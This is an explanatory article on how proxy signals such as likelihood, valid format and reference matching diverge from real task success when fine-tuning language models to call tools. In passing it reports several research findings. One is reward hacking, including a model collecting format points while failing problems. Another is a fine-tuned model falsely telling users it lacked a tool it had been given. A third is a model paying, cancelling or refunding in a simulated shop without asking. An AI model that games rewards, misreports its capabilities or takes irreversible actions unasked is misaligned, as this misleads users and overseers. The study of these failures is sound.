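# Proxy Training Signals and Real Task Success in Fine-Tuning Language Models to Use Tools

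## How language models are taught to call tools, and what counts as success

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model operate other software. The model itself only produces text, so to look up today's exchange rate or send an email for a user, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for the tool's arguments. Ordinary software then reads the request and executes it.

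Models learn to write such calls largely through fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Training needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. A tool call is meant to accomplish the user's task, but nobody can verify that directly for the millions of outputs a training run may produce. Developers instead use easier measurements, such as whether the call has a valid format or agrees with a stored answer. A measurable signal that stands in for task success is a *proxy*, and a model can score well on a proxy without completing the task.

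### From a request to an executed result

Take a user who writes, on Monday 7 December 2026, "Schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo tomorrow at 15:00". The assistant has a tool called `create_calendar_event`. The developer describes it to the model with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments: their names, their types and sometimes their permitted values. In JSON, the usual notation for such data, it could look like this:

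```
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "description": "Create an event and invite the attendee.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":      {"type": "string"},
      "date":       {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "start_time": {"type": "string", "description": "HH:MM, 24-hour clock"},
      "duration":   {"type": "integer", "description": "minutes"},
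      "attendee":   {"type": "string", "description": "email address"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "date", "start_time", "duration", "attendee"]
  }
}
```

A schema can also restrict an argument to a fixed list of values. The example weather tool in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit.

The developer's application sends the model the user's request together with the schema. The model answers with a call:

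```
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Leo",
    "date": "2026-12-08",
    "start_time": "15:00",
    "duration": 30,
    "attendee": "leo@example.com"
  }
}
```

The application parses this text, runs its own calendar code with the five values and sends the result back to the model, perhaps a short confirmation with an event number. The model then either writes another call or replies to the user, and the loop repeats until no calls remain. To fill in two of the values above, the model had to convert "tomorrow" to a date and find an address for "Leo", normally through an earlier call to a contacts tool.

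The model doesn't execute any of this itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model also never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and the result the tool returns. If the calendar code drops the attendee but still returns "event created", the model has no information that would reveal the problem.

### What success means for the meeting

*Task success* means that the assistant carries out the request as the user meant it, with no unwanted side effects. For the meeting, the calendar should end up with one new event, with almost any title, on 8 December from 15:00 to 15:30 in the user's time zone. The invitation should go to the Leo the user meant, the rest of the calendar should stay the same, and the assistant should accurately tell the user what it did.

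Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, wrote a definition of this kind that is strict enough for software to apply. They built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox, contacts and a task list. A task succeeds only if the final state meets every stated goal, the reply contains the required facts and no unrelated record has changed. The model must also follow rules of conduct, such as asking before an irreversible action and never repeating an action like creating an event, because a second identical call would create a duplicate.

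Fine-tuning on this simulated office raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, from 53% to 99% on the kinds of task it was trained on. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave it 45 meeting requests in which the user gave a first name that two contacts shared. The model never asked which contact the user meant, and it invited the wrong person in 22 of the 45 cases. A call that invites the wrong person still parses, fits the schema and runs without an error.

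They also scored the other 23 as failures, because their rules require the model to ask before it writes anything, even if it guesses correctly. This is stricter than the outcome definition above, which would count a correct guess as a success because the user got the right Leo. Both standards seem defensible, but they give different success rates for the same behaviour, so the choice of standard affects any reported rate of disagreement between a check and success.

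### How training changes the model

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it draws each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts those parameters so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce example outputs. For an example output with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, following a conversation x, training lowers the loss

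−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Kovalenko and Redchych compute it over the assistant's turns only, so the user's words and the tool's results serve as context and not as text to imitate. SFT never looks at what the model would have written by itself. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, see a weakness in this: they show a model that had learned from examples of careful reasoning, copied cues such as "but wait", and went on to use an unsuitable tool anyway.

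In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the *reward*, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fits SFT and RL into one scheme, in which both methods adjust the probability of tokens but differ in the source of the text and the weight given to each token. SFT uses text from a fixed dataset and gives every token a weight of 1, while RL uses text from the model and sets weights that depend on the reward and can be negative. Nearly all the information about what makes an output good therefore comes from the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with simple, equally weighted rules for a correct answer and the required format. The model's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking, in which outputs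 score highly without the quality the score should measure. Qian and colleagues applied the rule-based approach to tool calls. Their reward adds 0 or 1 for format to a number from −3 to 3 for agreement with a *reference call*, the call stored in the dataset as the correct one. They report a 15% gain over SFT models.

An RL method also needs some idea of what reward to expect on a given request, since a score of 2 may be poor on an easy one and excellent on a hard one. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate this. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the second model. It draws a group of G outputs for the same request and compares them with one another. Output i, with reward rᵢ, gets the *advantage*

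Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

Suppose the model writes four outputs for the meeting request, and the reward is 1 for a call that fits the schema and 0 otherwise. One output is correct, one invites the other Leo, one has 03:00 as the start time and one lacks a closing bracket. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The three calls that fit the schema each get an advantage of +0.58, and the broken one gets −1.73. If the reward were task success, the correct call would get +1.73 and the other three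 −0.58 each. So the choice of reward alone determines whether training encourages or discourages inviting the wrong Leo. If all four outputs had fitted the schema, every advantage under the schema reward would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group, even if some of the calls were wrong.

### Why developers use proxies, and which ones

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, using a pool of about 144,000 questions. One pass over a pool that size produces about 9.2 million outputs, and each needs a reward. Scoring a meeting request by task success would require running the call, checking the calendar and knowing which Leo the user meant. On a live calendar, every attempt would send an invitation to a real person. Some errors, such as inviting the wrong Leo, would not be discovered until the meeting.

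A simulation removes the danger, but someone has to build it, and it introduces errors of its own. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) created a mock telephone company with customer records, a simulated phone, and tools for both the agent and the customer, who was played by a language model. The simulated customer had an error rate of 16%, with 6% critical errors, down from 40% and 12% in the retail part of an earlier benchmark. A calendar assistant and a hospital booking system would each need their own simulation.

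Most training and testing therefore relies on a *check*, a proxy that marks an output as pass or fail or gives it a score. The table lists the common signals, roughly ordered by how much infrastructure they need.

| Signal | What software computes | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability that a model gives to a text | A fluent, probable call with the wrong date |
| Format | Whether the call parses and fits the schema | A start time of 03:00 |
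| Reference match | Whether the call agrees with the reference call | A reference call that itself has the wrong Leo's address |
| Answer match | Whether the final reply agrees with a stored answer | "Your meeting is booked for 15:00", with no event in the calendar |
| Execution | Whether the call runs without an error | An invitation to the other Leo |
| Final state | Whether the stored data end up as they should | The right event, plus a stray email that the comparison does not cover |

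An execution check can be less strict than a comparison with a correct reference call, even though it takes more computation. For example, it accepts an invitation to the wrong Leo, which the comparison would catch. But a comparison can also be too strict. If it requires the exact title "Meeting with Leo", it rejects "Leo, 30 min", though no user would complain about that title.

### Measuring the gap

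A *false pass* is an output that passes the check although the task failed, and a *false fail* is an output that fails the check although the task succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for people who design tests of AI agents, uses the term "outcome validity" for the ideal in which the task succeeds if and only if the evaluation is positive, so that neither error occurs. This condition must hold for every output, so an overall pass rate equal to the success rate is not enough to satisfy it.

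Write V for "the output passed the check" and S for "the task succeeded". The outputs that passed are those that passed and succeeded together with the false passes, and the outputs that succeeded are those that passed and succeeded together with the false fails. Hence

P(V) = P(V and S) + P(V and not S)

P(S) = P(V and S) + P(S and not V)

and, after subtraction,

P(V) − P(S) = P(V and not S) − P(S and not V).

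The gap between the pass rate and the success rate is the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails. Since one subtracts from the other, a small gap can hide large errors in both directions. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 outputs through a check and also finds out, at whatever cost, which tasks really succeeded:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 700 | 150 | 850 |
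| Failed the check | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 outputs, 850 pass the check and 750 succeed at the task, so the pass rate (85%) is 10 points higher than the success rate (75%). The check is wrong about 200 outputs, with 150 false passes and 50 false fails. Of the 850 outputs that pass, 700 (82%) succeed, but 150 of the 250 outputs that fail the task (60%) also pass. If 100 of the correct passes became false fails, the pass rate would drop to 75% and match the success rate, even though the check would be less accurate.

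False passes and false fails that cancel out may be tolerable to someone who wants only an overall success rate. They don't cancel out in training, because a false pass rewards a mistake and a false fail penalises a good call. The error rates also apply to the model whose outputs were checked. Training changes what a model writes, so error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold afterwards, and checking whether they do requires a fresh sample with known outcomes.

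### Two benchmarks and a measure of reliability

Results in this field often come from two families of benchmarks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, scores single-turn requests mainly by whether the structure and values of a model's calls match reference calls. τ-bench scores customer-service conversations between an agent and a simulated user, largely by the final state of a database, and τ²-bench extends it to cases where the user also has tools.

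A "BFCL score" can mean several things. According to *BFCL v4*, a documentation page for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, single-turn calls make up only 20% of the overall score in version 4. Agentic tasks such as web search count for 40%, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and "hallucination" tests for 10%. The hallucination tests check whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of those offered fits.

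An average success rate also doesn't show how reliably a model succeeds. τ-bench introduced *pass^k* to measure this. It is the probability that a model succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. Pass@k instead requires at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is pᵏ. With c successes in n recorded attempts, the usual estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts that contain only successes. Raising k reduces the credit for lucky guesses. A model that chooses between two Leos at random, and gets everything else right, has a pass^1 of 50% and a pass^4 of about 6%.

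In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, published pass^1 and pass^4 figures for a newer test, τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a collection of documents. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%, whereas leading models routinely exceeded 80% pass^1 on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. If every τ-Knowledge task had been equally hard for GPT-5.2, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%. The much higher actual figure means that it solved some tasks nearly every time and many others seldom or never.

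## Likelihood as a sign of a useful or correct call

Likelihood, the probability that a language model gives to a text, is the easiest signal to compute. It takes one pass of the model over the text, and nobody has to judge whether a call was right. Toolformer, an early system, used likelihood to select which calls to train on. Supervised fine-tuning uses it more directly, by training the model to raise the likelihood of example calls.

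### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to produce its own examples of tool use, without large amounts of human annotation. They took GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a calendar that returns today's date. Their procedure had four steps.

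1. A prompt with a few examples asks GPT-J to add calls to a passage of web text. Where the model gives a high enough probability to the marker that opens a call, it writes several candidate calls.
2. Software runs every candidate and records the result.
3. A filter compares how well GPT-J predicts the following words with and without the call, and discards calls that don't help enough.
4. The surviving calls go into the passage at their positions, and GPT-J trains on the augmented text with the ordinary next-token loss.

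For the third step, let the passage consist of tokens x₁ to xₙ, and let a call stand just before token xᵢ. For any string z placed in front of the passage, the loss on the words after the call is

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), with j running from i to n.

The weights w are 0.33 for the first token after the call, then 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, and zero from the sixth token on. Only the next five tokens count, which favours calls placed right where their result is useful. The filter computes the loss under different prefixes:

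L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = min( L(empty string), L(call without its result) )

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. L⁻ includes the call without its result because a question can reveal part of the answer. For example, "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" already indicates that a length is coming, and that should not count as a benefit of the tool.

The weights add up to 1, so with natural logarithms, a score L⁻ − L⁺ of s means that the next five tokens became eˢ times as probable, as a weighted geometric average. Schick and colleagues published ten scored calls with their own judgement of whether each was useful. Six are below.

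| Call | Score | Factor eˢ | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search on a war memorial, before a sentence about its builder | 5.49 | 242 | Yes |
| Question about the length of the Nile, before "6,853 kilometers" | 2.08 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", in an advertisement | 0.92 | 2.5 | No |
| Translation of a Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey | 0.70 | 2.0 | Yes |
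| Calendar call, before "Easter Egg Hunt" | 0.33 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Calculator call dividing 85 patients by 23, which is a percentage | −0.02 | 0.98 | No |

The search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, unrelated to the advertisement, yet the advertisement's next words became 2.5 times as probable. No threshold τ separates the good calls from the bad ones here, because any τ high enough to exclude the pop single also excludes the Easter call and the translation.

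Ten hand-picked calls can't give an error rate, but the high scores mostly belong to useful calls. Schick and colleagues even see some benefit in the useless calls that pass the filter, since a model trained on a few of them learns not to follow every result blindly. They couldn't simply raise the threshold to remove more of these calls, because the filter left 3,680 examples with calculator calls at τ = 0.5 and only 138 at τ = 2.0. They set the threshold separately for each tool so that enough examples remained.

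### Agreement with the page

The filter measures how much a call helps predict the text on the web page, even if that text is wrong. One of Toolformer's examples reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with a calculator call that returns 0.29 just before the percentage. If the page had misprinted the percentage as 39%, the calculator's correct answer would make the next token less probable and the filter would discard the call, but it would keep a call to a broken calculator that returned 0.39.

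The filter does track whether GPT-J needs help predicting the next words. If it doesn't, L⁻ is already low and a call can improve little. But no user is making a request, and a call that a user would want may not help predict the next five tokens. This matters most for tools that act on the world. `create_calendar_event` from the earlier example returns a short confirmation, which would hardly help a model predict the next sentence of a web page, even if a user wanted the meeting. All five of Toolformer's tools only return information. Running thousands of sampled calls would also have been reckless if some of them had sent invitations. The score also ignores how much computation a call takes, a limitation that Schick and colleagues acknowledge.

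Toolformer's training data also contain no chains of calls, in which one call uses another's output, because Toolformer samples the calls for each tool independently. Booking the meeting with Leo requires such a chain, since the second call needs the address that a contacts lookup returns. Sampling chains might not have been enough, because the filter scores each call separately. For example, the right way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for …" depends on the year, so a model may need to look up the date before it can ask about the right year. The date alone barely helps to complete the statement, so the calendar call would probably fail the filter. On a test made of such statements, Toolformer used the calendar for 0.2% of the examples.

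### What Toolformer gained

Training on the filtered calls still produced large improvements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on several tests. T-REx is part of LAMA, a collection of statements that are each missing a fact. ASDiv contains maths word problems, MLQA asks questions in various languages about an English paragraph, and WebQS (Web Questions) contains factual questions.

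| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| MLQA, Spanish | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, Arabic | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| WebQS | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

Toolformer beat a model about 25 times its size on LAMA and the maths problems. LAMA suits the method well because completing a factual sentence is almost exactly what the filter selects for. On the maths tests, Toolformer used the calculator for 97.9% of examples and scored more than twice as high as the version that couldn't call tools.

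The multilingual results are weaker. The translator helped in all six languages, but Toolformer still did worse than the GPT-J it started from in German, Chinese and Arabic. Schick and colleagues blame the fine-tuning text, and a GPT-J they trained on the same web pages without any tool calls also got worse in those languages. In Hindi, where GPT-J scored close to zero, Toolformer used the translator for only 7.3% of the questions.

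Toolformer's score of 26.3% on WebQS depends on a change to the decoding. Under *greedy decoding*, where a model always writes its most probable next token, Toolformer called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%, hardly better than without tools. To get the higher score, Schick and colleagues made the model open a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most probable tokens, which happened on every question. The model had probably learned how often calls appear in its training text, where nearly every position continues with an ordinary word. That frequency is right for predicting the text but far too low for answering questions.

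The probability of the opening marker did carry some information about when a call would help. With greedy decoding on T-REx, the model called a tool for 40.3% of the statements and got 44.3% of the others right, compared with 34.9% of all statements when it made no calls. So it tended to call where it would otherwise have failed. With the ten-token rule, it called a tool for 98.1% of the statements and lost this selectivity.

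### The imitation loss

Training examples now usually contain a complete tool call, which SFT trains the model to reproduce. Developers usually report the loss as an average over tokens, and most tokens in a call are brackets, quotation marks and argument names that any trained model gets right.

Suppose the reference call for the meeting with Leo has 40 tokens, one of which is the duration, 30. Model A assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the other 39 tokens but only 0.4 to the duration, with the remaining 0.6 on "60". Model B assigns 0.96 to each of the 40 tokens.

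| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per token | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Duration under greedy decoding | Always 60 minutes | Always 30 minutes |
| Chance of reproducing all 40 tokens by random sampling | 27% | 20% |

Model A has the lower loss, but with greedy decoding it books the wrong duration every time, while B never does. The loss measures how likely a model is to reproduce the whole example when it samples each token from its predicted distribution, and A is better at that, as the last row shows. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which removes B's occasional errors and turns A's 60% preference for the wrong duration into a certainty.

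This is mostly a problem for developers who use the average loss to compare models or to decide when to stop training. The loss works better as a training signal. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the gradient on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. For model A, 1 − p is 0.6 on the duration and 0.01 on each of the other tokens, so further training on this example would concentrate on the mistake.

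But the loss penalizes any departure from the example, even a harmless one. Several titles would suit the meeting, so a good model might give the first word of the example's title a probability of 0.3. The loss on that token is 1.20, higher than the 0.92 for model A's wrong duration. The paper on critical tokens makes the same point about written reasoning, where replacing "calculate" with "determine" leaves a solution correct but other single-word changes make it wrong. In the previous section's terms, the loss produces a small false fail at every token where the model had a good alternative.

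SFT also scores each token as a continuation of correct text. In training, the model predicts the duration after a correct tool name and date, but in use it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) think it contributed to a setback when they trained a model on another model's maths solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped during the first few passes over the data, then rose above the starting level and finally slipped a little.

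### Loss and benchmark scores

A falling loss often accompanies better tool calls. *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026), a paper about software for Tenstorrent's AI chips, includes a demonstration SFT run that trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 11,300 examples from ToolACE, a public dataset of function calls. The loss on held-out examples fell from 0.448 after one training step to 0.302 after 25 steps and 0.252 after 300 steps, when the run ended. The typical probability of a correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The average score over five single-turn categories of BFCL rose from 64.8% to 88.5%.

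Part of that gain comes from notation, because the base model often wrote a reasonable call in a form that BFCL's parser couldn't read. When Moritz and Dong accepted any list of calls in its output, its score rose to 75.8% without any training. Kovalenko and Redchych, whose simulated office appeared in the previous section, made a similar comparison by re-reading the answers of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, did so for a model that they taught to handle requests in Tajik.

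| Model and test | Before SFT, strict reading | Before SFT, lenient reading | After SFT | Share of the gain that lenient reading recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, BFCL single-turn average | 64.8 | 75.8 | 88.5 | 46% |
| Phi-4-mini, BFCL calls written by the benchmark's authors | 0.0 | 24.7 | 74.5 | 33% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B-Base, BFCL requests in Tajik | 20.7 | 31.7 | 64.1 | 25% |

So between a quarter and a half of these gains came from learning the expected notation, and the rest seems to reflect better calls. For Phi-4-mini, Kovalenko and Redchych found that after SFT the model made calls where it had previously written prose, and made several calls when the request needed several. Its score on requests for parallel calls to one function rose from 12% under lenient scoring to 78%.

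Imitation works well for teaching notation, the habit of calling tools, and how to choose and arrange them, because an example shows the model exactly what to write. The benefit can extend beyond the tools in the training set. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that SFT raised one 7-billion-parameter model's recall in choosing tools by 45% on the dataset's own test. The models improved less on outside benchmarks, where precision rose by up to 25.8% for choosing tools and 18.1% for writing the calls.

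The loss is a poor guide to the size of such gains. Moritz and Dong ran the same fine-tuned model, with the same held-out loss, under two prompts. It passed 93.5% of BFCL's simple tests with the prompt that matched the training format and 84.8% with the other.

In the Tajik project, the model's likelihood on Tajik text improved while its English tool calling got worse, so a better likelihood on one kind of text was no evidence about another kind. Before SFT, Saidzoda and colleagues trained the model on about 1.5 million Tajik web documents to teach it the language. The loss on that text fell smoothly from 6.6 to 1.7, while the model's score on English tool calls, under strict reading, fell from 77% to zero. The model had lost the special markers around a call, but that wasn't the only damage, since a lenient reading gave 35% after the first pass over the documents and 10% after the second.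 One pass of SFT on tool calls then brought the English score back to 77%.

Kovalenko and Redchych had a similar surprise when they trained models to make bad calls *less* likely. Their first-round loss had several mistakes, one of which was that it penalised the closing tag of a bad call, which a good call needs too. The training curves looked excellent, with the loss on bad calls at zero, but in use, models from two of the training methods left between 29% and 68% of their tool calls unclosed.

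### More weight on the tokens that matter

If a few tokens decide whether a call is right, the training loss can give them more weight. *SimpleTool* (2026), a system that generates the function name and the arguments in parallel, gives the name a weight of 2 in its loss because a wrong name invalidates the rest of the call.

Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026), in *HobbyLM*, tested such weights in a 500-million-parameter model. They multiplied the loss by 3 on tool names, by 2 on argument values and by 1.5 on argument names. On 400 held-out requests, the share of calls that exactly matched the reference rose from 38.5% to 39.5%, or four more requests. The scores for tool names and arguments also rose by about a point. A difference this small could be noise. Some of the remaining errors were valid calls to the wrong tool, and penalizing errors in the name more heavily doesn't give a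 small model the understanding it needs to pick the right one.

Weights can also depend on the model's uncertainty instead of the token's role. Zhang and colleagues multiply the loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token, and use this alongside RL. For model A above, the duration would rightly get a weight of 0.24 and every other token about 0.01. However, the formula is designed to give very improbable tokens little weight too, to protect the model from examples too unlike its own writing. If A had given the correct duration a probability of 0.01, that token would have had as little weight as a closing bracket, so a confident mistake would have been the hardest to correct.

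### Learning when not to call

*Abstention* means making no tool call when none is appropriate, and BFCL labels the requests that test it "irrelevance". Even without fine-tuning, leading models abstained on an average of only 80.2% of these requests in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026). SFT on tool calls often makes abstention worse.

In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a model with 600 million parameters initially gave direct answers to 35% of 48 prompts that needed no tool. After SFT on a dataset in which almost every reply was a tool call, it answered none of them directly, and on a wider set it called a tool for 70 of 72 such prompts. The Tajik model shows the same pattern. During SFT, its loss fell from 0.88 to 0.24 and its calls became much better, but its abstention rate on English requests that needed no tool fell to 31%, from 62% for the original model. On Tajik requests, it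 fell to 7%, from 31% under the lenient reading. There were only 29 such requests in each language, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a drop to 2 correct out of 29 is hard to attribute to chance.

The lenient reading matters here because BFCL counts any answer without a readable call as a correct abstention. Under the strict reading, the original model appeared to abstain on 90% of the Tajik requests, largely because the parser couldn't recognise its calls. Phi-4-mini scored 100% before training for the same reason.

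Kovalenko and Redchych traced the effect to particular examples, after first encountering the opposite error. Their fine-tuned model reached 99% in their simulated office, where the tests showed no sign of a problem, but its score on BFCL's author-written calls fell from 88.0% before training to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests without making a call, and in most of those cases it told the user that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. About 780 of the roughly 21,000 training examples contained stock refusals of this kind.

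When they removed the refusals, the score recovered to 84.8%. But every remaining example from the public datasets contained a call, and the model abstained on 180 of 240 requests, down from 213 before any training. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, training on the same data reduced abstention from 81% to 35%. The typical mistake was to call the tool nearest in topic, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest.

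They then tried two ways of restoring abstention. After they added tasks in which the necessary tool was missing from the list, the model again abstained on 180 of these requests. Adding 1,500 examples in which a tool on the right topic was present but couldn't do the job raised abstention to 215 of 240, slightly above the original model. But in a simulated shop that it had never trained on, the new model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 64 times in 547 tasks, compared with 24 times before the change and 7 times for the original model.

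*HobbyLM* describes a very small model that, after training on single calls, abstained on 15.3% of irrelevant requests and got 22.7% of simple calls right. Ganesan and colleagues then added longer conversations, in which many turns were ordinary prose. When these made up 21% of the training mix, abstention rose to 90.7% and accuracy on simple calls fell to 0.7%. They think the model learned that a reply is usually text, but not how to tell a suitable tool from an unsuitable one. This can happen with an imitation loss because a model can lower the loss considerably just by matching how often the examples contain a call.

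SFT doesn't have to damage abstention. In Moritz and Dong's run, abstention rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.0%, and ToolACE includes replies stating that no function applies. The mix of examples seems to matter more than the use of SFT itself.

Still, balanced examples may not be enough where the right decision depends on the model's own abilities. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks ranging from sums any model can do to problems that require a tool. They tested which tasks each model could solve alone, then wrote SFT examples that gave a direct answer for those tasks and a tool call for the rest. With 900 examples, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in all three models they trained. The number of calls fell by 18% in one model and rose slightly in the other two. One of those two, Qwen3-4B, made 0.941 calls per task before any training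 and 0.998 after training on 6,000 examples. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that a different training recipe would do better.

Later RL won't necessarily correct the habit. *PRIOR* (2026) found that more tool use in the SFT examples didn't reliably lead to more lasting or better-judged tool use after RL that rewarded only the final outcome. In models trained on the most tool-heavy examples, the tendency to start a call collapsed during RL.

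Sun and colleagues also tested likelihood as a guide to when a tool is necessary, using the probability that Qwen3-4B gives to opening a call as its first token. Toolformer's decoding rule used a similar quantity. They compared it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to write. In both cases, software began the model's reply with a sentence announcing either a direct answer or a tool call, depending on the signal. At about 0.76 calls per task, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with first-token probability and 90.4% with the probe. Asking the model whether it could manage without tools gave 87.1%. The activations evidently held usable information about when a tool was necessary, and the first-token probability reflected only part of it.

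## Valid format as a sign of a correct call

If software can't parse a tool call, the call does nothing for the user, however sensible it was. Format is also easy to check, since this takes only a parser and a schema and no reference answer. Developers reward valid format in RL and also enforce it during generation through *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the format.

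### Format as a reward

A format reward usually checks that an output contains certain tags in a certain order. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), a training environment for models that examine medical images with tools, requires reasoning, a tool call in JSON, more reasoning after the result arrives, and a final answer, each between its own tags. *GlobalRAG* (2025), a system that learns to answer multi-step questions by retrieving documents, gives a reward of 1 if the output fully follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

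A call that invites the wrong person can still earn the full format reward, so developers combine that reward with one for correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL for language models, describes a model that collected format points while failing the problems, and recommends multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a scheme in which a badly formatted output gets 0 and no further grading, while a well-formatted one gets 0.1 and is then graded further.

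The table below shows the advantage of a well-formed but wrong output, calculated with the GRPO formula from the first section. Each group has four outputs, exactly one of which is malformed.

| How the rewards combine | One of the four is correct | None is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Added: 1 for format, plus 1 for correctness | 0 | +0.58 |
| Multiplied: 1 only if well formed and correct | −0.58 | 0 |
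| Small format reward: 0.1 for format, 1 in total if correct | −0.49 | +0.58 |

If the format and correctness rewards are added, training never discourages the wrong output in these groups. Multiplying them fixes this, but the model then learns nothing from a group with no correct output, not even the format. The small format reward of 0.1 works well when some output is correct. When none is, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which gives the 0.1 as much effect as a reward of 1. Training on hard requests can therefore still reinforce wrong calls as long as the model sometimes gets the format wrong. Qian and colleagues also add the two rewards for tool calls, but they give format far less weight.

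### Format as a constraint

In constrained decoding, software works out before each token which tokens the format allows next. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the model draws from

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), with u running over A,

for t in A, and every other token gets probability zero. The result always parses, provided the model finishes writing it. The computing cost is modest: Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a loss of 5% to 21% in tokens per second on a current engine.

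The formula can also change which action the model takes. Suppose the user has two contacts called Leo, and the model assigns probability 0.7 to starting a question ("Which Leo?") and 0.3 to the brace that opens a call. If the format allows only a call, the brace gets probability 1, and the model then selects one of the two contacts.

A stricter schema rules out more calls. The first column of results below uses the calendar schema from the first section. The second uses a stricter schema, from a calendar experiment by Ray, that forbids extra arguments, sets a minimum duration of 1 and requires dates and times to follow the right digit pattern.

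| Error in the call | First section's schema | Stricter schema |
|---|---|---|
| Missing closing bracket | Rejected | Rejected |
| Duration "half an hour" | Rejected | Rejected |
| Date "tomorrow" | Accepted | Rejected |
| Duration of 0 minutes | Accepted | Rejected |
| Date 2026-13-45 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Start time 03:00 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Duration of 180 minutes | Accepted | Accepted |
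| The other Leo's address | Accepted | Accepted |

The first schema accepts "tomorrow" because it gives the date format only in a description, which guides the model but is ignored by a validator. A stricter schema could reject the impossible date, though published schemas often omit even limits that the tool itself applies. No general schema can exclude the last three errors, since each would be correct for some other request. Both schemas also produce a false fail when they reject a duration of "30" in quotation marks, which calendar software could easily convert to a number.

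### The constraint tax

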